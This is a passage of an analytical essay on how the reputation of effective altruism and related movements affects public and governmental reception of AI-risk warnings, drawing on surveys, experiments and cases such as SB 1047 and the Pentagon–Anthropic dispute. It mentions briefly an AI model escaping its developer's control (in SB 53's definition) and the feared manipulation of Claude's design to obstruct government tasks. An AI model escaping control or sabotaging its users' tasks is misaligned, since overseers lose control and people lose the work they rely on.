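The content of the message made a large difference and the messenger almost none. Of the more than a dozen outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger affected only one. A positive text from a scientist made people somewhat keener on a fridge with AI. With that many outcomes, at least one such result would appear by chance about half the time, so this one needs no special explanation.

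This experiment is weaker evidence against messenger effects than it seems, because the journalists were reporting scientists' findings, so readers could trust or distrust the same scientists in both versions. Neither messenger had a known party affiliation, financial interest or unusual philosophy. The experiment suggests that a campaign gains little by having a professor instead of a newspaper report the same research, but it didn't test whether readers would respond differently if the professor were a longtermist.

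Brodeur and colleagues also found that people who read about AI's electricity use became about 10 points more pessimistic, on the 200-point scale, about AI's effect on humanity in general. This bears on the argument about distraction, because worry about one problem with AI seems to have spread to others, as it did in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese experiment that used messengers with more obvious interests. In April 2026, 635 adults looked for 40 seconds at a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo. The post was attributed to scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI. Zhang measured how credible people found the post and how much they feared AI, among other things. The published dataset includes a description of the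 design but not the findings. With about 106 people for each source, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between two sources of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. People might therefore find a company a fair amount less credible than scientists without the difference being statistically significant.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read one of four texts, chosen at random. Stuart Russell's text summarised the fear that AI will not share human aims, Bill Joy's dealt mainly with other technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's vividly described the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk, served as the baseline. As in Engagious' tests, the author and the argument both differed between texts, so if Russell's text changed experts' views more than Aschenbrenner's, his reputation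 and his reasoning could explain the difference equally well.

### Surveys before and after a warning

Some researchers have asked people about AI, shown them a warning and asked again. One of the earliest such studies was *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023), a survey of 500 American and Dutch adults for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks. Each of ten groups of 50 read an article or watched a video. The participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

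No control group answered the questions twice without seeing a warning in between, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the warning. People who have just watched a video about AI killing everyone can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. They may also give a higher number because they have spent ten minutes thinking about the question.

Videos raised estimates more than articles did, by an average of 4.8 points. The difference could be due to the messengers, since the videos featured Musk and Stephen Hawking, or to the video format, and the survey cannot separate the two. Any effect Musk had in 2023 is also a poor guide to his effect now, because many Americans have since changed their minds about him.

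*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The 89 people who completed both surveys estimated the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

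The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40% to 60%, so a few people moving up one range could shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

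This study is unusual because the speaker leads an organisation at the centre of the rationalist community. His ties evidently did not stop part of the audience from moving towards his view. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People put off by MIRI's history probably didn't attend. Another 40 people answered the first survey but couldn't be matched to the second. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the reported average rise is too high. Soares was also one of the two researchers, so a replication by someone else would be especially useful.

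### Experiments on the speaker's party, religion or movement

The closest thing to an experiment on a speaker's politics comes from the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that had publicly opposed federal limits on state AI laws. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans. They first showed respondents statements about AI by five public figures, with the names removed.

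Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment" won the most agreement, at 60%. 44% agreed with the statement by Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that AI works against "the working man". 38% agreed with Altman's hopes for scientific progress, and 35% with David Sacks's call to cut red tape. Marc Andreessen's statement, which calls AI possibly the best thing our civilisation has ever made and its development a moral obligation, won the least agreement, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing.

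These numbers measure the appeal of the words alone. It is hard to oppose moral discernment, so the Pope's 60% is not evidence of his authority. If Toscano and Stone had shown the same statements with names to a second random group, the difference between the two groups would have measured the effect of the messenger. But Americans divided almost evenly over Andreessen's vision without knowing that it came from a billionaire who had called himself a "TESCREAList", so some of the hostility to such people may be a response to what they say.

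Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment that randomly varied a candidate's party. Each respondent considered either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district. The candidate favoured either making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Respondents said whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

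Both Trump voters and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make companies liable. Support for limiting state regulation hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, even among voters on their own side, but not elsewhere. A party label therefore doesn't determine how voters react to a position on AI, at least when the position is concrete and involves children.

Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are bad at predicting their own votes. Their experiment also tested reactions to what candidates would do, and none of the candidates warned of a catastrophe. A Republican might react quite differently to a Republican senator who says AI could kill everyone than to one who wants to fine a chatbot company.

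No published experiment seems to have varied the speaker's religion or membership of a movement while keeping a warning about AI catastrophe the same. Campaigners have hardly tried different kinds of speakers either. *Messages, frames and messengers* (2026) was written by a communications specialist who had worked on climate change for ten years. In that field, the British charity Climate Outreach trains people whom sceptical audiences trust. The specialist looked for an organisation that trains doctors, religious leaders or other non-experts to talk about AI risk, and found none.

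The missing experiment would attribute one warning to a pastor, a computer scientist, an effective altruist and a speaker with no stated affiliation. Detecting a three-point difference between speakers would require 4,400 people per group, or 17,600 for all four. Testing whether the effective altruist's affiliation hurts the warning's reception by three points more among Republicans than among Democrats would require about 8,800 people from each party for each speaker. With only two speakers, that is roughly 35,000 people, more than three times as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

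## Surveys of what the public knows about these movements

Calling a speaker an effective altruist in a biographical note can change how readers respond only if they know the movement or learn about it from the note. Few Americans knew about it before September 2026. When the Trump administration's attacks began that month, Scribner still introduced effective altruism to readers as an "obscure philosophy".

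The best evidence comes from Pulse, a survey of US adults that Rethink Priorities repeats to track opinion on charitable giving, various causes and effective altruism. In the second round, from February to April 2025, about 5,600 people took part and 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism. When the researchers asked for an explanation, only 1% to 2% gave one that suggested they really had. The researchers also asked about "globally neutral advocacy", a term they had made up, and 8% claimed to have heard of it.

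### How researchers check whether people know the movement

Respondents first picked the terms they had heard of from a long list. Those who picked effective altruism then said whether they had at least a basic understanding of it and, if so, explained it in their own words. To meet the stricter of two standards, the explanation had to refer unambiguously to a core idea, such as doing the most good through charity or a career, or to someone linked with the movement. A mention of a scandal also counted. Under the looser standard, vaguer answers counted as well. The researchers rejected definitions copied from the internet.

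Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*, a survey of 6,130 Americans from April 2022, explains why so many checks are necessary. Most people who overstate their knowledge probably do so without lying, because they don't want to look ignorant and they give themselves the benefit of the doubt when a phrase sounds familiar. "Effective altruism" is especially likely to cause this mistake because both words are familiar. Many respondents worked out a good definition from the words alone, and some admitted doing so.

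Even the stricter standard probably lets through some people who shouldn't pass. The list in the 2022 survey included "gastronomic realism", a philosophical term that almost nobody has come across. About 2.8% of the whole sample claimed to know it, compared with 10.4% of those who met the stricter standard for effective altruism. The researchers suspect that some of these people had looked up effective altruism before explaining it. The standard also excludes people who once read about the movement but forgot what it was, though the researchers think overestimates are the bigger problem.

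These are Rethink Priorities' estimates for US adults since 2022. The 2024 figures come from the first round of its Pulse survey, which had 4,890 respondents.

| Survey | Claimed to have heard of effective altruism | Met the looser standard | Met the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 12% | 2% | under 1% |
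| February to April 2025 | 12% | 1% to 2% | about 1% |

The decline may be due to a change in method rather than to Americans forgetting about effective altruism. In 2022 the researchers asked everyone who had picked the term to explain it, but in 2025 they asked only those who claimed a basic understanding, which by itself would lower the later figures. They found no reliable change between the two rounds of Pulse.

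A poll without these checks can be very inaccurate. In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they were familiar with effective altruism, and 22% said yes. Of those, 81% approved of it, though most were probably responding to the pleasant sound of the name.

Longtermism was no better known. In 2025, 5% of people claimed to have heard of it, fewer than claimed to have heard of the invented term. About 1% to 2% recognised Nick Bostrom or William MacAskill, roughly the same share as claimed to recognise a made-up person. Torres calls both men "TESCREALists", along with two better-known businessmen, Sam Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried. Altman was known to 18% of people, Bankman-Fried to 20% and OpenAI to 62%.

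### How much the movement's reputation could affect national opinion

These figures limit how much dislike of effective altruism could directly reduce public agreement with warnings about AI. The highest estimates in the 2025 survey are that 2% of adults know about effective altruism and that 28% of those dislike it. Even if everyone who dislikes it rejected the warnings for that reason alone, national agreement would fall by only about half a percentage point, which is too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

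So the movement's reputation can't directly explain much of the public's opinion of AI risk up to 2025. It also doesn't explain the growing political divide well. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share among conservatives hardly changed. For most of that time, very few people in either group could have said what an effective altruist was.

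The ceiling doesn't apply to indirect effects. A senator or newspaper editor who dislikes the movement can influence many people who have never heard of it. Voters can also distrust rich technologists with plans for humanity's future without having a name for them. Such a voter may distrust Altman's warnings as much as a reader of Torres does, and a survey about the names of movements would not detect this.

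### What people think of effective altruism

In the 2025 survey, 65% to 70% of people who were aware of the movement had a positive opinion of it and 20% to 28% had a negative one, depending on how the researchers defined awareness.

If about 1% of the 5,600 respondents met the stricter standard, these percentages come from only about 56 people, and the margin of error is at least 12 percentage points either way. *Pulse 2024* reported 51% positive and 38% negative opinions among people who met that standard. Rethink Priorities reports no reliable change between the two rounds, and with groups this small, chance could easily produce the much more favorable results in 2025.

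Among people who met the stricter standard, those who had also heard of FTX, Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency exchange, liked effective altruism less. They gave it an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who hadn't heard of FTX. The scandal may well have caused some of this difference, but people who have heard of FTX probably follow the news more closely than others and may have read other criticism of the movement.

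At the end of the survey, the researchers described effective altruism to everyone who hadn't heard of it. They explained that the movement uses evidence to find the best ways of doing good and compares charities by what they achieve per dollar, and they listed its main causes, including "risks to the long term future, such as artificial intelligence". Of these people, 57% responded positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. Mentioning AI evidently didn't put many people off, although the survey had no version without AI for comparison.

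More Democrats than Republicans liked the description (67% to 50%), but only 10% of Republicans disliked it. Opinion had become slightly less favourable since 2024, most of all among Republicans, older people and those with less education. The drop came more than a year before the administration's attacks, so the attacks can't have caused it, but the administration may have made use of an existing difference between the parties.

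The description was also favorable. Many Americans who first heard of effective altruism in September 2026 heard about it from officials who called it dangerous, so the 57% figure poorly predicts what they concluded. It does suggest that most of them had no prior objection to the movement's ideas, which gave both its critics and its defenders a chance to make the first impression.

The 2025 survey is too old to show how many people know of effective altruism now. Singer (2026), a philosopher who helped to launch the movement, claims in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* that most people familiar with its tenets support it, though he gives no figures. His claim is consistent with the 2025 results, but the people familiar with the movement may be a very different group after weeks of attacks. If another 10% of the country has learned of it from its opponents,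 the opinions of the original 1% or 2% barely affect the average.

### Opinions of human enhancement

Public reactions to transhumanism may depend less on people knowing the name, because someone who has never heard the word can still recoil from a brain implant or want to live to 150. Both kinds of reaction were common in Immordino, Macis and colleagues' experiment on enhancement.

People who are wary of changing the human body might also be more worried about AI, since both involve powerful new technologies that are hard to reverse. If so, the people most willing to believe transhumanists' warnings about AI would also be the most likely to dislike their other views. People enthusiastic about brain implants might like the transhumanists but doubt their warnings.

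The two attitudes could be correlated without an association effect. A religious person might object to both life extension and superintelligence because they believe people should not try to play God, without connecting either to a movement.

### Public opinion after the collapse of FTX

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 was the first large test of how a scandal would affect effective altruism's reputation. Newspapers around the world covered it, and many articles mentioned the beliefs of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a 2023 post, brings together surveys of the public, students and people in the movement.

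The American public barely reacted to the collapse of FTX. Awareness of effective altruism stayed low, and about 99% of those who had heard of it did not mention FTX. Their opinion of the movement remained positive and may have improved. People who knew of both effective altruism and FTX rated the movement about 1.5 standard deviations lower. That would be a very large difference, but the estimate is very uncertain because few people were in this group.

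The results for students were similar. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers found 233 students who had encountered effective altruism, and 13 of them (5.6%) brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism asked the organisers of university groups how worried they were about their reputation on campus. The average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they hadn't noticed any effect.

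The interviewers had asked students what effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. One reader of the post pointed out that these questions could miss negative opinions. A student who discovered the movement through a podcast in 2019 and lost all respect for it in 2022 would answer "a podcast", which wouldn't reveal the change of opinion. The reader suggested asking people directly whether they had concerns about the movement and what those were.

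Effective altruists, who knew more about the scandal than the general public, reacted much more strongly. In December 2022 their average satisfaction with the movement was about 7.5 out of 10, between half a point and one point lower than before the collapse. More than 30% had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. Of the 951 people with ratings from both before and after, 43% had become less satisfied and 4% more satisfied.

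This suggests that averages for the whole public could hide serious damage among the few outsiders who follow the movement. According to the 2023 post, some people claimed that those working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. One of its authors found this plausible, but suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimate how much other people care about the movement's troubles. Another reader asked about machine learning researchers, academics and the San Francisco technology scene, and guessed that opinion there was far worse than among the public. The author knew of no plans to survey these groups.

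A national survey is almost useless for settling this. A sample of 5,600 includes about one in every 48,000 American adults, so it would include, on average, less than one member of a profession of 20,000. Rethink Priorities surveyed more educated and better-informed Americans in February and March 2023, but it is hard to tell whether their opinions had changed without an earlier survey of the same groups.

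Policy staff probably know more about effective altruism than the average voter does. In the 2022 survey, 11.7% of people with a graduate degree met the looser standard for having heard of it, compared with 3.7% of those who had only finished high school. In the 2025 survey, awareness was highest among people aged 25 to 45 and rose with income. Graduates of a few elite universities also knew more about the movement than other graduates did. Many congressional aides, journalists and AI researchers have this background.

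If a third of the aides who work on technology policy know of effective altruism, and 28% of those dislike it (the least favourable estimate for the public), then about 9% of the aides would have a reason to discount a warning from an effective altruist. That figure is a guess, but it is more than 15 times the upper limit for the public, and a single aide can sometimes stop a bill. Evidence on whether this happens has to come from what legislatures and agencies do.

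### Why people rejected the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. In a survey by the team that runs Pulse, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

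The team then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed, and why. 342 people disagreed, and the team sorted their explanations by theme, with some fitting more than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 explanations |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
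| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

None of these themes concerns the signatories, their motives or their ideology. The last category contains only two answers, so the researchers would probably have listed complaints about who was behind the statement if more than a few people had made them. The closest theme to a complaint about strange beliefs is the charge of science fiction, which was rare.

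Most of these people disputed the claim itself. Many of those who preferred other priorities compared AI with nuclear war and pandemics, a comparison prompted by the statement's wording, and climate change also came up often. Younger people were especially likely to answer this way (43.3%, against 27.8% of older people). This resembles the critics' complaint that extinction talk distracts from more urgent problems, but a person can reach that view without having read anything about longtermism.

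The answers are weaker evidence about what caused people's opinions. Someone who didn't know who had signed the statement could hardly object to the signatories. People are also often wrong about why they believe things, as Cohen's students were about welfare. A respondent who disagrees because they dislike Silicon Valley might sincerely say their reason is that climate change is more urgent. The sample came from an online panel, and the median age of those who disagreed was 30, so older Americans may have had different reasons.

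In the team's surveys, women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support regulating it or pausing its development. After seeing the results, one reader suggested that people judge AI risk by whether others like them are worried about it. If that were a strong influence, women should be harder to convince than men, because the cause's spokesmen are mostly "nerdy white men". Women might still be more worried than they are now if they heard the warnings from other women.

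## Cases from legislatures and government agencies, 2023 to 2026

Congressional aides and agency officials are much more likely than voters to know what effective altruism is, so its reputation could matter in government even if it barely affects national polls. The evidence comes mostly from public disputes in which someone used a tie to the movement against a fellowship, a grant, an appointment, a bill or a company. Researchers can usually find out who made the accusation, what the accuser stood to gain and whether the accuser succeeded, but they can't rerun the dispute without the tie to see whether it changed the outcome.

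### Local officials before the disputes

A survey of local officials gives a rough baseline for American officials' views. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties. If each wave included about 200 Republicans, the 95% confidence interval for their 25-point rise would be roughly 16 to 34 points.

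The two parties disagreed more about policy than about what AI would do. Only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52% did not. Officials who lack that confidence have to rely on someone else's judgement, so their advisers' reputations could matter a great deal.

Both waves of the survey came before the first major reports on effective altruists in Washington, and the questions were about AI, not the people warning of its dangers. Republican officials became more supportive of regulation while people with ties to these movements were issuing some of their best-known warnings, but ChatGPT is a more likely cause than the warnings.

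### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, lists some of their workplaces. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently helped unveil a plan for licensing AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Defense Department, the State Department and two congressional committees that were helping write AI rules.

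Critics called this a conflict of interest and feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict tech companies now. The accusation helped campaigners who wanted such rules, and no company obviously gained from it. Conservatives could use the same facts differently. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, stressed the left-wing money behind the fellowship, while Lazzaro treated the fellowship as Silicon Valley lobbying from the inside.

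Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active role in choosing or placing the fellows. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it funds, ran the programme under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay people to work in Congress and the federal government.

The programme survived, and about two years later the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Many fellows had since taken permanent government jobs. Horizon had started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, which belongs to the couple behind Open Philanthropy, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum".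 Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI.

By then the policy at issue had also changed, and the Examiner focused on export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support because they want to limit China's military use of AI. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 that would make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. A chipmaker that wants to sell to China would gain if Congress came to see such controls as an effective altruist project, though nothing in the article suggests that a chipmaker was behind it.

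Some of this criticism is fair whether or not AI is dangerous, because the public can't see which paragraph of a bill an aide drafted or which expert an aide decided not to call. The offices involved evidently thought the help was worth the criticism. If other offices quietly turned fellows away because of the reports, there would be no public record.

### NIST, RAND and Paul Christiano

In late 2023 the Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI systems. It placed the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. On 14 December the leaders of the House Science Committee sent NIST a letter about the institute's research grants. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), from the Office of Representative Valerie Foushee, lists six signatories,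 three from each party.

The letter criticised NIST for a lack of transparency and for not announcing an open competition for the grants. It also criticised AI safety research in general, saying that its findings were often self-referential. Politico made the connection to effective altruism. It reported that the dispute centred on a possible grant to the RAND Corporation, a large think tank it described as tied to tech billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, is a prominent figure in effective altruism.

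Other researchers who wanted the money stood to gain most from an open competition. The letter asked how NIST was choosing whom to fund, so NIST and RAND could not have answered it by denying any link to effective altruism. The House Science Committee doesn't seem to have objected to Matheny himself. He had testified before it on AI only six months earlier, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of that June hearing. The institute went ahead, and in March 2024 Schumer announced up to $10 million for it. It is unclear whether RAND lost a grant because of the letter.

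The objections to Paul Christiano were much more explicitly about his beliefs. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop the method of training AI systems on human ratings that most chatbot companies now use. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the institute. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also said NIST had rushed his hiring.

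The report relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation" but did not say whether they worked at NIST. It named nobody who had resigned or threatened to. It quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's tasks, such as assessing whether AI could help people make biological or nuclear weapons. Kaushik also thought the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, should reconsider the appointment if it would drive out NIST's best scientists.

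Raimondo appointed Christiano the next month. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists him as head of AI safety. An Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* called the VentureBeat report controversial and included an official defence of the new leaders as "the best in their fields". Even if every detail of the report was true, the objections did not prevent Christiano's appointment.

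Two years later a similar appointment did fall through. By then the Trump administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, then replaced him with Chris Fall, an official from Trump's first term. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

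These two appointments are weak evidence that ties to effective altruism became more damaging between 2024 and 2026. Christiano's critics objected to effective altruism, while Burns's problem was a link to Anthropic, which the administration was fighting in court, so a former Anthropic researcher with no ties to effective altruism might well have lost the job in April 2026 too. The president had also changed between the two appointments.

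### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction and received money from Open Philanthropy.

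Opponents said that the bill came from doomers and dealt with science-fiction dangers. They also accused the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, of a conflict of interest, because he had co-founded an AI-testing start-up that might have gained customers from the law. Hendrycks gave up his stake in response. Wiener usually replied to critics that the bill asked large companies to do what they had already promised to do.

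Meta, Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which all had money at stake, opposed the bill. Some academics also opposed it, mainly because they feared it would harm openly shared models. But others in the industry disagreed. Elon Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic concluded after several amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

The attacks on SB 1047's sponsors did not stop the legislature from passing it by large majorities in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, in a message that did not mention effective altruism. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

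Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 may not give his real reasons. He could have written the same message if he mainly feared that AI companies would leave California, or if he privately thought that the bill's sponsors were cranks. His later actions are better evidence. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes deaths caused by a model that has escaped its developer's control. His signing of SB 53 makes it less likely that he vetoed SB 1047 because he disliked the people worried about such risks.

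The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 required less of companies and the Center for AI Safety's political arm was no longer an official sponsor. Either change could have helped. I think the weaker requirements are the better explanation, since they addressed the objections companies had raised for most of 2024, but two bills aren't enough evidence to be sure.

### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

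In a post on X two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that it can afford and smaller competitors can't. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

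Sacks's original charge was about profit, but effective altruism became prominent in his argument a few weeks later. Fortune (2025) reported in November that he was blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires, the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a few donors.

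The two accusations fit together awkwardly, because an ideologue believes the warnings about AI, while a company that issues them to hurt its competitors need not. They could both be true of different people, since a company can profit from fears that others sincerely hold. But a listener who accepts one accusation needs the other less to explain why Anthropic talks about danger. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere, and pointed out that the capture story suited both the White House's accelerationists and some of Anthropic's rivals. The story also suited investors in AI start-ups, and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

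Anthropic's leaders responded by stressing how much they agreed with the administration. Jack Clark, the co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei compared the company's position with that of Vice President JD Vance. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder and a well-known Democratic donor, also defended the company. His support may have reassured Democrats, but it probably did little to persuade a Republican White House.

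There is little evidence that the attack changed any decision. The administration already wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act, a law on catastrophic AI risks, that December. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Sacks was still accusing Amodei of regulatory capture.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious case began as a contract dispute. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

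On 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In his post, which the EA Forum discussion *Department of War* reproduces in full, he accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism". He also wrote that Anthropic's "true objective" was a veto over military operations, and that no military contractor could do any business with the company. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products.

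The accusation helped the Pentagon present a dispute over two contract terms as a question of loyalty. Anthropic's competitors also benefited, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly afterwards. Comparing the two contracts would be useful, because if the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic, distrust of Anthropic must have mattered more than the limits.

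Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) came out the same day and did not address the remark about effective altruism. It argued that current AI models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the military, also defended the limits on their merits. His office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026) called them "commonsense policies" with wide public support. In the EA Forum discussion, some commenters were proud that Hegseth had named the movement. Another warned that it had a public relations problem with half the American political spectrum that its members were making worse.

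Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws against it. The case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California produced the better evidence about motives, since the government had to hand over the documents that supposedly justified its decision. In March, the court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* described a dispute over whether the company or the department should decide which uses of AI are safe. In August, its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge, Rita Lin, found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated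 against a critic.

An appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security tasks. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, wrote in November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

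Neither court's reasoning depends on Anthropic's ties to effective altruism. In Lin's view, the government was punishing the company for its public criticism. The majority in Washington relied on what the company might do to its product. A supplier with no ties to any movement could have angered the Pentagon just as much by refusing the same two uses and complaining publicly. But someone who already thinks a supplier serves a hostile ideology will more readily believe that it would sabotage its own software. The ties may therefore have made the punishment harsher without starting the dispute.

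An anonymous source offered some evidence for this in June, after government export controls led Anthropic to take its newest models offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes the source, who was familiar with the administration's thinking, as saying that the company had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" between it and the administration. But the White House gave a more specific reason for threatening the controls, saying that Anthropic had given access to its Mythos model to an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

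The Mythos case also shows that officials can act on a warning from a company they dislike. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that on 17 April, seven weeks after Hegseth's post, the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was preparing to meet Amodei about the model. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's concern about what Mythos could do to the financial sector helped to reopen talks with the company. The National Security Agency was reportedly already using the model. These officials could see what the software did, so they had less need to trust its makers.

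### Where the message got through

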